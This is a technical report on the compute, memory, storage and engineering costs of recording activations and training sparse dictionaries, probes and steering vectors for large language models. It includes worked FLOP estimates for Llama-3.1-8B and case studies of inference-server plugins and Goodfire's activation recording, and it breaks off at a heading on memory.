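# Compute and engineering costs of interpreting and steering large language models

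## What has to be computed, stored and paid for

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, this means recording the numbers the model computes while it processes text and working out what they represent. Steering also requires access to these numbers, because an operator changes some of them during a run to change the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

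Interpreting and steering a large language model takes processor time, memory, disk space and a good deal of human labour. The amounts vary greatly between methods, but the computing bill depends mostly on the number of parameters in the model, the width of its layers, the amount of text, and the number of times the model has to run.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (or feed-forward) block, which works on each token separately.

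Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given token. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that this additive structure is important because it lets researchers split the final prediction into the contributions of individual components. It also means that steering can be as simple as adding one more vector.

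The calculations below all use Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. It has 8 billion parameters, which are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so every activation in its residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers. It is a dense model, meaning it uses practically all of its parameters to process every token.

A forward pass runs text through all the layers once. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal number would change the output. Training needs both, and so do some interpretability methods that don't change the model.

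Running a model also has two phases with very different costs. In prefill, the model processes existing text, many tokens at once. In decode, it generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

### The methods in brief

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the statement being processed is true. Training it requires labelled examples. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

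A steering vector is a direction that an operator adds to a model's activations during a run to push its behaviour towards a trait. The usual way to compute one is to take the average activation over prompts that bring out the trait and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite.

A dictionary is a sparse network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The best-known type, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns by reconstructing the activations it receives. Researchers don't have to pick the concepts in advance, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

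Activation patching replaces one activation with the corresponding one from a different run and measures how much the output changes, which tests whether the output depends on that activation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many such replacements from a few passes, with some loss of accuracy.

### Counting operations

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in a forward pass. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for the example model.

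The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this from a single matrix multiplication. The backward pass computes one gradient with respect to the weights and another with respect to the input activations. Earlier layers need the second to compute their own gradients. Each gradient takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the original, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token and the two passes together take 6N, or 4.8 × 10¹⁰ in the example. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses the same factor of six to budget compute for training runs. Interpretability methods that need gradients only for activations, such as attribution patching, can skip the weight gradients and use roughly 4N in total.

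The 2N rule ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the fuller version:

forward FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

In the example model, the second term is about 3% of the first at a context of 2,000 tokens, which is small enough to ignore. It grows with context, and by this formula attention takes as much compute as everything else at about 60,000 tokens. How To Scale Your Model counts attention roughly twice as heavily and puts that point at eight times the model's width, or about 33,000 tokens here. On either count, a study of long agent transcripts will take noticeably more compute than the 2N estimate.

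Converting FLOP into money requires knowing how fast the hardware runs. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, its H100 graphics processors (GPUs) each sustained between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of their theoretical peak. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, a GPU performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, enough for forward passes over about 90 million tokens with the example model, or forward and backward passes over about 30 million. A billion tokens of forward passes would take about 11 GPU-hours. Meta's engineers tuned their code heavily to reach this rate, so a research script will probably run slower.

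Decode is slower mainly because the processor must fetch all the weights from memory to produce each token, and it then does very little arithmetic with each weight. imec's *What is your GPU* explains this using the number of operations per byte fetched, which is high in prefill and low in decode. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives figures for one Google chip, the TPU v5e. At that chip's memory speed, fetching the example model's weights would take about 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

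Operators close the gap by serving many requests together, so that each fetch of the weights is used for more tokens. On that chip, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 240 tokens at a time. An experiment in which the model writes long answers one by one can therefore cost far more than one in which it reads the same number of tokens as finished text, even though the FLOP counts match.

### What has to fit in memory, and what has to go on disk

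The example model stores each weight as a 16-bit number, according to the configuration printed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). At two bytes each, its 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves about 64 GB for everything else.

Part of that memory holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For the example model, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.1 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens, and each simultaneous conversation needs its own.

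A backward pass needs much more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until it has used them to compute the gradients. How To Scale Your Model estimates about 20 stored vectors per layer per token if nothing is recomputed. That makes 5.2 megabytes per token in the example, so the free 64 GB would fill up at around 12,000 tokens. Engineers can save memory by discarding some of these values and recomputing them when needed, but this takes more time.

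The activation for one token at one layer takes 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes. This hardly matters during an ordinary forward pass, because the model can discard each activation as soon as the next layer has used it. But saving the activations for a billion tokens takes 8.2 terabytes at one layer and about 260 terabytes at all 32. The text itself, at roughly four characters per token, would fit in 4 gigabytes. Recording a single layer therefore takes about 2,000 times as much space as the text, so large recording jobs become as much a storage problem as a computing one.

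### Why parameter count alone misleads

So far N has stood for the size of the model, the computation per token and the memory, which scale together in a dense model. Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, for which a single number can't represent all three.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a layer with 128 experts, four of which are used for any one token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2, and notes that all the parameters must still be held in memory.

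According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion on each token. The 2N rule applies to the active parameters, so a forward pass takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, the same as for a dense model with 13 billion parameters. Applying the rule to the total would overestimate the compute more than threefold. Memory, however, depends on the total. At 16 bits, Mixtral's weights take 94 GB, compared with 26 GB for the dense model, and do not fit on one H100. A researcher who allows memory for only the active parameters will be unable to load the model.

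Some people keep idle experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, but *MELINOE* (Raje, Nayak and Joshi, 2026) reports that moving experts back and forth causes serious delays. It fine-tunes the model to favour fewer experts in each text, which raises throughput by 1.2 to 3 times over efficient baselines. For interpretability, this has the drawback of slightly changing the model under study. Bulk work benefits little in any case, because a batch of tokens needs every expert that any of its tokens selects, and with enough tokens that approaches the full set (*MoE-Spec*, 2026).

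The size of an activation doesn't depend on either count. Activations from a model with hundreds of experts per layer and a width of 4,096 would take up the same disk space per token and layer as the example model's.

### Four kinds of cost

Zhang and colleagues give each method a single cost grade, rating patching high, probing medium and adding a steering vector low. The grades are a sensible first guide, but they don't show when the costs arise or how often. It helps to distinguish four kinds of cost.

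One-time preparation is the work a team must do before it can use a method, such as collecting activations, fitting a probe or training a dictionary. The team does this once per model, but may have to repeat it when the developer changes the weights.

Patching needs almost no preparation, so nearly all of its compute goes to individual questions, where each replacement needs its own forward pass. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 100-token prompt takes 3,200 passes, or about 13 seconds of GPU time at the rate above. Separately patching each of the 14,336 neurons in every MLP block, at every position of the same prompt, takes about two days.

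Once a method runs on live traffic, the computation it adds per token matters. A linear probe at one layer does about 8,000 FLOP per token, one two-millionth of the forward pass, and adding a steering vector takes even less. Dictionaries need far more compute and memory. Zhang and colleagues put their usual width at 16 to 128 times the width of the model. At 16 times, computing the features at one layer adds about 3% to the compute of the example model's forward pass, and computing them at all 32 layers roughly doubles it. At 128 times, a dictionary for a single layer would take 8.6 GB of memory, more than half as much as the model itself.

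No simple formula like the 2N rule for compute estimates how much time people will spend on engineering and analysis. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. If the test fails, they go back and improve the parts or the description. Faster processors shorten only part of this cycle. Researchers using probes skip the decomposition because they start from a concept and look for it in the network, but they have to choose the labelled data carefully. With steering, people have to try different strengths and look for side effects.

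A method can be low in one of these costs and high in another. A dictionary is hard to justify for a single question but may be worthwhile for a thousand, if its features answer them. A developer serving a trillion tokens will consider the third kind of cost before the others, while the first kind may rule out a method for a doctoral student with one GPU. The grades below assume a model of roughly the same size as the example.

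| Method | One-time preparation | Per question | Per token in deployment | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Low: activations for labelled examples, then a quick fit | Very low for the same property; a new property needs a new probe | Negligible | Moderate: choosing and checking the labelled data |
| Steering vector | Low: average activations over two sets of prompts | Low to moderate: trial generations at several strengths | Negligible | Moderate: tuning the strength, looking for side effects |
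| Dictionary | High: bulk recording, then a training run for each layer | Low: finding the active features | Moderate at one layer, high at all layers | High: labelling features and testing the labels |
| Activation patching | Very low: pairs of matched prompts | Moderate to very high: one forward pass per replacement | Rarely applies; a tool for analysis | High: designing the pairs and interpreting the results |
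| Attribution patching | Very low: the same pairs | Low: a few passes, but with more memory for gradients | Rarely applies; a tool for analysis | High: the same work, plus confirming the main findings with real patches |

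## Running a large model and recording its activations

Before training a dictionary or fitting a probe, a team has to run the model over text and save its activations. The fastest software for running language models gives little access to activations, and software that gives full access can be more than forty times slower. The difference hardly matters for a hundred prompts, but with a billion tokens it can turn a job that takes hours into one that takes weeks.

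### Research libraries

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a general-purpose library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function called a hook to any component of a model, which runs each time the component produces an output. The hook can copy the output to record an activation, or return a changed version to steer the model.

Writing hooks by hand gets laborious when an experiment touches many parts of a model, because every model names and arranges its components differently. Libraries such as TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene and baukit handle much of this work. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value while the model processes "The truth is the", which makes it continue with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines of code with plain PyTorch hooks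 and three with NNsight.

NNsight collects the researcher's instructions in an "intervention graph" before executing them. This graph records which internal values the experiment reads and which it changes. NNsight then merges the graph with the model's own sequence of operations and runs both together. The merged sequence can't contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on a value that the model computes from that edit's result.

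The four libraries differ little in speed. On the same machine, activation patching on 32 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds in each. Loading the model took 4.5 to 6 seconds in three of them and about 21 seconds in TransformerLens, probably because it converts every model to a standard format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore advise choosing by features and convenience.

Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which operators use to answer many requests at once, are much faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the usual PyTorch library for language models. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from a British government code repository, adds recording and steering to vLLM. Its developers tested it by recording one layer for every token while OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, wrote 1,000 completions. The plugin was 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster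 than TransformerLens, but about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

A version of NNsight that runs on vLLM took 10.6 times as long as the plugin. In a provisional test, a newer version matched the plugin on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The plugin's developers warn that they ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had tuned their software.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports a smaller gap for steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with plain vLLM, NNsight increased the delay between output tokens by 154% and TransformerLens increased it by 443%. OrigaMI, the paper's own extension of vLLM, increased it by 1.2%.

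Research libraries still suit many experiments. A patching study may need access to individual attention heads or neurons, and attribution patching needs gradients, which NNsight can provide. The vLLM-Lens plugin gives access only to the residual stream. For a short job, a researcher will spend more time adapting a server than waiting for a library to run the experiment.

Careless code can waste as much time as a slow library. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) compares its program for the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token, with an earlier one. The earlier program ran the model again for each layer, and ran at 0.6 tokens per second with Llama-3.1-8B on four GPUs. The new program records all layers in one pass, saves only the newest token's activations at each step,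 and converts everything at the end. It reached 20 to 25 tokens per second on the same machine.

The saved data were small. For a model with the shape of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers and a width of 8,192), each type of activation takes 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens. The paper also reports similar speeds for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but these need confirmation because the caption of the table listing them still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results.

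### Shared remote services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large open models loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight and adds one setting to run it remotely. NNsight sends the intervention graph to NDIF, which runs it during the model's forward pass and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

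Remote execution saves the researcher from loading the model, which takes longer for larger models, but it adds a network delay to every request. This delay is roughly the same for models of any size. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

Several people can share one copy of a model because an intervention graph keeps their edits separate and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, ran arbitrary code from each researcher, so every user needed a separate copy of the model. Petals, a shared system, splits a model across volunteers' computers. To patch an activation, it has to send it to the researcher's computer and back in the middle of a forward pass. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary text processing and much faster for patching.

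Remote services work well for experiments that reduce a large computation to a few numbers before sending anything over the network, but poorly for recording activations in bulk. At 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in the Petals comparison, downloading the 8.2 terabytes of activations for a billion tokens at one layer of the example model would take 38 hours, while the forward passes would take 11 GPU-hours. NDIF also offers only a selection of open models, though it may be the only way for a group without large GPUs to study them.

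### Why fast servers make recording hard

Inference servers use several techniques to run faster that change the shape, order or location of activations. A hook that works in a research library may therefore fail on a server or record the wrong numbers without an error message.

Continuous batching forms a new batch for every forward pass from whatever requests are waiting. The server joins their tokens end to end, so three prompts of 200, 50 and 700 tokens become one table with 950 rows and, in the example model, 4,096 columns. The table doesn't mark where each prompt starts, so the recording code has to look this up in the server's bookkeeping. *vLLM-Lens* reads each request's identifier and starting row, and uses them to assign rows to requests.

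The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes the last row of the activation table as the activation of the last token. This is correct as long as the server handles one prompt at a time. When a batch contains several prompts, the last row belongs to whichever prompt the server put at the end, so the code can record the activation of the wrong prompt.

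Chunked prefill splits long prompts into pieces and processes them in separate forward passes, which limits the memory each pass needs. If the server uses pieces of 8,192 tokens, a 20,000-token transcript is processed in three passes, which may also include tokens from other people's requests. To recover a token's position in the transcript, the recording code has to add the lengths of the earlier pieces to the token's position within its own piece.

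Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then add these results. A hook that copies the data before this addition gets only a partial result. After the addition, every GPU holds the same complete residual stream, so the plugin records on only one GPU to avoid storing eight identical copies on an eight-GPU machine. But it has to steer on every GPU, because each continues the computation from its own copy.

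CUDA graphs reduce the time the CPU spends launching GPU operations. A forward pass consists of many small operations, and during decoding each one is so short that launching it can take a noticeable share of the total time. At startup, vLLM records the sequence of operations in a dummy forward pass, which it can later replay with a single launch. It needs a separate recording for each batch size. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that recording time grows linearly with both model size and the number of batch sizes.

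When the GPU replays a CUDA graph, it repeats the recorded operations without running any Python code, so an ordinary hook never runs. The simplest remedy is eager mode, which turns CUDA graphs off and launches every operation separately. This adds little time in prefill, where each operation involves a lot of computation, but it slows down decode. Blum and colleagues attribute the long delays they measured with NNsight and TransformerLens to eager execution.

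Some values never reach the GPU's main memory. Attention scores show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and some methods for detecting hallucinations or jailbreaks need them. FlashAttention, which servers use by default, computes these scores in small blocks and discards them. Blum and colleagues found that recomputing the scores reduced throughput by 19.9% for Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens. Their modified version of FlashAttention, which keeps only scores above a threshold, reduced throughput by 5.2%.

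Each server also has its own quirks. vLLM stores the residual stream in two parts, and *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, explains that a hook has to add them together. A program that copies only one part will still get a vector of the right length, and a probe trained on it might work to some degree, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

Several of these mistakes raise no error, so teams need to compare a sample of recorded activations with those from a slower, trusted library. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia did this on more than 50 models for interp-engine, its vLLM-based software. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the comparison uncovered several incorrect outputs in other tools.

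Newer tools have reduced the conflict between speed and access. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that by default builds recording and steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs, so that they run during replay. The plugin has ready-made components for recording layer outputs, recording attention inputs, and steering. Its developers advise users to hook as few places as possible, because recording a lot still takes time and memory.

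OrigaMI also works inside CUDA graphs. It reduced throughput by 1.84% on average across nine monitoring and steering methods and four models. It offers eight access points in each layer, but someone has to place them by hand for every new model architecture. interp-engine offers 34 standard points. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though a demonstration with the same model finished only about seven times faster. All of these figures come from the tools' developers.

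| Way to run the model | Speed | Flexibility | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research library | Low: 8 to 45 times slower than a server plugin in one test | High: nearly any component, and gradients in some libraries | Low for small models; the researcher has to find workable batch sizes |
| Existing server plugin | High: between about 1% and 20% slower than the plain server | Limited to the access points that the plugin offers | Low if it supports the model |
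| The team's own modified server | High for the task it was built for | Whatever the team builds | High: requires knowledge of the server's internals |
| Shared remote service | No loading time, but a network delay for each request; slow for bulk downloads | High, but only for the models on offer | Lowest: needs no large GPU |

### Recording three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes in detail how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified a server to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. The company wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, enough for a first dictionary. Recording them at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of an unoptimised speed, would have taken 347 days.

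The engineers started from their own copy (a fork) of SGLang's code and tried to change as little as possible. They chose SGLang over vLLM because they expected it to need fewer changes.

Goodfire's engineers then restricted the job to prefill. A model computes essentially the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it, so they could prepare the model's answers in advance and feed them back as finished text. Using only prefill also let them leave out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode.

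Kimi K2 Thinking ran on eight GPUs at a time, and each one held only part of most intermediate results. The engineers copied the residual stream just after the MLP block added its output. The GPUs had already combined their partial results by then, so the engineers needed no extra code to put the pieces together.

The next task was to move the data off the GPU without making the model wait. The main processor, the disk and the model all work at different speeds, so the engineers divided the transfer into three stages:

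1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, an area of its own memory that the program has set aside in advance. This copy is fast, and the model can then continue. The program also places a short note in a queue, saying where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to.
2. A separate thread on the main processor reads the queue and waits until the GPU has finished the copy. It then moves the activations to a fixed area of ordinary memory, which the GPU can write to directly.
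3. A third thread sorts the activations, compresses them and writes them to disk.

Continuous batching and chunked prefill make sorting necessary. The third thread cuts each batch into its original texts and labels every piece with the text's identifier, its position and its chunk number. Getting this right required a close reading of SGLang's code, where fields such as the list of sequence lengths mean different things in prefill and decode. If the labels were wrong, researchers would later see the wrong words next to each feature and might misinterpret the whole dictionary.

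The finished system processed 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. Ten nodes together processed 140,000 per second, so 3 billion tokens took just under six hours. The computing cost follows directly:

10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

After compression, the activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Each node had to write about 154 megabytes per second, a rate that ordinary storage can sustain. According to Goodfire, a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

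The company reported all of these figures itself, in a blog post that also advertises engineering jobs. The 480 GPU-hours cover only the recording. Generating the model's answers beforehand took additional time, and so did the engineering, for which the post gives no figure. For comparison, the example model would need about 33 GPU-hours for the same number of tokens.

Smaller studies of models this size need much less compute. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model. The run took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs, or about 1.2 GPU-hours. The same evaluation with Gemma 3 27B took about 0.07 GPU-hours. A team with access to 16 large GPUs can therefore test a probe on a trillion-parameter model in minutes without writing its own server code.

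### Storing activations or generating them again

A team that trains dictionaries can save the activations to disk first, or it can run the model during dictionary training and discard each activation after use.

Google DeepMind stored activations for Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). The team recorded three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. At 32 bits per number, 8 billion tokens from a single site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB (110 terabytes). All the sites of the two smaller models took about 17 PiB, roughly 170 times as much.

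The team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Storage also let the team change a dictionary's sparsity or retrain it at any time. The team writes that generating activations during training would have looked better if it had known all the settings in advance. That approach also looks better for teams with little disk space or slow disks.

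Disk speed is a serious constraint because a sparse autoencoder is a very small network and processes data quickly. In one example, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At about 13.7 kilobytes per activation, that is roughly 1.25 GB per second, consistent with the paper's statement that training one sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B requires more than 1 GiB per second. Training ten separately would require ten times as much.

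The team therefore placed shared data servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads its own section of the data and keeps a number of batches in memory for several training jobs to use, so one read from disk can supply data for many dictionaries. If a job falls behind, the server goes through the data again and supplies what the job missed. As a result, the jobs don't all see the same data in the same order, which the team accepted to gain speed.

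A small buffer in memory avoids the need for a large archive. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 dictionaries covering 128 positions in the example model, refilling and reshuffling such a buffer at regular intervals. Archiving the activations from all 128 positions would take about a petabyte per billion tokens at 16 bits, whereas a buffer of a million activations from one position takes 8.2 GB. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a library from the research group EleutherAI that generates all its activations during training.

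The model then has to produce activations as fast as the dictionary trains on them. At the batch of 4,096 activations every 45 milliseconds, training uses about 91,000 tokens per second. An H100 running Gemma 2 9B at 400 trillion FLOP per second processes about 22,000 tokens per second, so one training job needs about four H100s running the model to supply it. A team can train several dictionaries on the same activations at once, but only if it has enough GPUs.

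Which option is cheaper depends heavily on prices. If, in round numbers, a GPU-hour costs $3 and a terabyte of rented storage costs $20 per month, a billion activations from one layer of the example model cost $33 to generate and $164 per month to store. Storing them for a month saves money only if it avoids at least five further runs. This result differs greatly from the estimate by Lieberum and colleagues, who expected theirs to hold in general. A company with its own disks may pay far less for storage, and the team's hardware may have run the model more slowly than assumed here.

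Storing activations becomes more economical relative to recomputing them as models get larger. At the same prices, Goodfire's recording would cost $1,440 to repeat and $660 per month to store, so avoiding one repetition would pay for two months of storage. The number of active parameters grows much faster with model size than the width does, so the cost of computation rises faster than the cost of storage.

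Storing activations is better when a team studies a large model at a few layers and expects to train many dictionaries over several weeks. Generating them during training is better for a small model, a single run with known settings, or a job that covers so many layers that the archive would become unmanageable. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) suggests storing a limited set of activations and replaying it as a middle option.

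Software for training cross-layer transcoders can now either store activations or compute them as needed. These transcoders need activations from every layer, so even a small model produces a lot of data. Draye and colleagues estimate about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B. They found that reading stored activations was faster than computing them, and that storage saved time overall once training used each activation several times. They report that rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the files reduced the archive to around 4 terabytes. But they also say this shrank the data by at most 3.6 times, which would leave at least 5.5 terabytes, so the 4-terabyte figure is probably a little low.

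Compressing activations may change the features a sparse autoencoder learns, but the effect is difficult to measure because training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained sparse autoencoders on original and compressed activations from GPT-2 small and counted how many features reappeared. Only 70.5% reappeared when one in a million stored values was changed by the smallest possible amount, and only 23.0% when the data stayed the same but the random seed changed.

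Yeung used this 23.0% as a minimum, reasoning that compression is acceptable if it does less damage than a change of seed. Simple rounding to 4 bits failed, at 15.6%. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and a few positions in each activation hold much larger numbers than the rest, so most of the 16 values are wasted. Rescaling each position separately before rounding raised the result to 38.0% without making the files larger. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, hardly changed among the formats that passed, although the share of matching features fell from 60.6% to 37.6%.

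For the example model, 4-bit storage would shrink the archive for a billion tokens from 8.2 to about 2 terabytes. Storing the activations would then save money once it avoided two runs a month. Yeung found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, but both models are small and the training runs were far shorter than Gemma Scope's, so a team planning a large run should test the method on its own model first. Yeung's procedure requires four training runs and two evaluation passes for each site.

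An easier way to save space, if the model computes in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is to store the activations in that format too. This loses no information and takes half as much space as storing them at 32 bits. According to Yeung, the widely used library SAELens still stores them at 32 bits by default.

### Putting the activations in random order

Activations come out of the model in the order of the text, and those from the same document resemble one another. Training a dictionary on them in this order would fill each batch with long stretches of a few documents, and the dictionary could learn patterns that come only from the order. Researchers therefore have to shuffle the activations themselves, which take up far more space than the text. Shuffling only the documents would still leave each document's activations together, because the model has to process each document from beginning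 to end.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling the data became a bottleneck in the company's early work on dictionaries. At first the data fitted on one GPU and were easy to shuffle. When they no longer fitted, the engineers divided the work among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled result.

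By 2023 the dataset had grown to 100 billion activations of about 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, and shuffling it took days. If each job could hold 100 gigabytes in memory, shuffling would need 1,000 jobs. Each job would read all 100 terabytes, so together they would read 100 petabytes.

The engineers replaced this with a method that shuffles the data in several passes. In the first pass, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it, and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the activations for the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain those for the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs to be shuffled, but that is a separate task and 100 times smaller. Any part still too large for memory goes through another pass.

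With 100 GB of memory per job, the arithmetic for 100 terabytes is as follows:

- The first pass turns one shuffle of 100 terabytes into 100 shuffles of 1 terabyte.
- The second turns each of these into 100 shuffles of 10 GB.
- The third shuffles each group of 10 GB in memory and writes the final result.

Each pass reads the dataset once, so the three passes read 300 terabytes, about 1/330 of what the earlier method read. Each additional pass multiplies the size of dataset that can be shuffled by 100, so three passes are enough for up to a petabyte and four for up to 100 petabytes. Anthropic says shuffling stopped being a concern after this change.

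A complete shuffle may not be necessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled Gemma Scope's activations only within groups of about a million. For Gemma 2 9B, such a group takes up about 14 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. If documents are 1,024 tokens long, the limit used for Llama Scope, each group mixes activations from about 1,000 documents, and a batch of 4,096 activations contains only about four from each. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a complete shuffle would bring no significant improvement but didn't test this systematically. If they are right, a new team can skip the distributed shuffle and use a buffer in memory.

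## Training a sparse dictionary

Once a team has recorded and shuffled its activations, it can train the dictionary. Training a sparse autoencoder of ordinary size for one layer of the example model takes about 18 GPU-hours, a fifth of the time needed to produce the training data with the model. Training becomes expensive when a team trains hundreds or thousands of autoencoders, or a few extremely wide ones.

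### The network and its loss

An SAE consists of two matrices of weights with a simple function between them. The encoder turns an activation x into M feature values f, and the decoder turns those values into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

M is the dictionary's width, and the function σ sets most of the feature values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a vector of the same length as the activation. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. In the example model, an activation has d = 4,096 numbers, and a dictionary with 65,536 features might describe it using 50 of them.

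Training adjusts both matrices to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty the network could use thousands of features for every activation, and a person would learn little from any of them.

Laboratories have limited the number of active features in different ways. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalised the sum of the feature values in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which also pulls the values of useful features towards zero. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active features instead. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest feature values for each activation, which set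 the number of active features directly.

### Counting the compute

Each matrix has dM weights, which makes 2dM in total. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, as it does for a language model:

training FLOP per token ≈ 6 × 2dM = 12dM

This is the dense count, in which the processor multiplies every weight even though nearly all feature values are zero. Sparse kernels avoid much of that work. Training can also skip the gradient for x, because the SAE has no earlier layer to train, which lowers the dense count to 10dM.

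The formula gives nearly the same hardware utilization that Lieberum and colleagues reported in Gemma Scope, which was 50.8% of peak. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 numbers, so a batch of 4,096 activations should take 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP at a dictionary width of 131,072. Each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, each with a peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second, which works out to 52% of their combined peak.

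For the example model, a dictionary with 65,536 features takes 3.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, a fifth of the model's forward pass. The two costs are equal when 12dM = 2N:

M = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ / (12 × 4,096) ≈ 325,000 features

Training a dictionary with a million features takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass, and training one with 16 million takes about 50 times as much. If the team needs only the middle layer's activations, it can stop the forward pass there, and training then takes as much compute as running the model at about 163,000 features. Below that size, a team saves the most compute by using the same activations for several training runs. Running the model accounts for little of the total compute when the dictionary is much wider.

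### Memory

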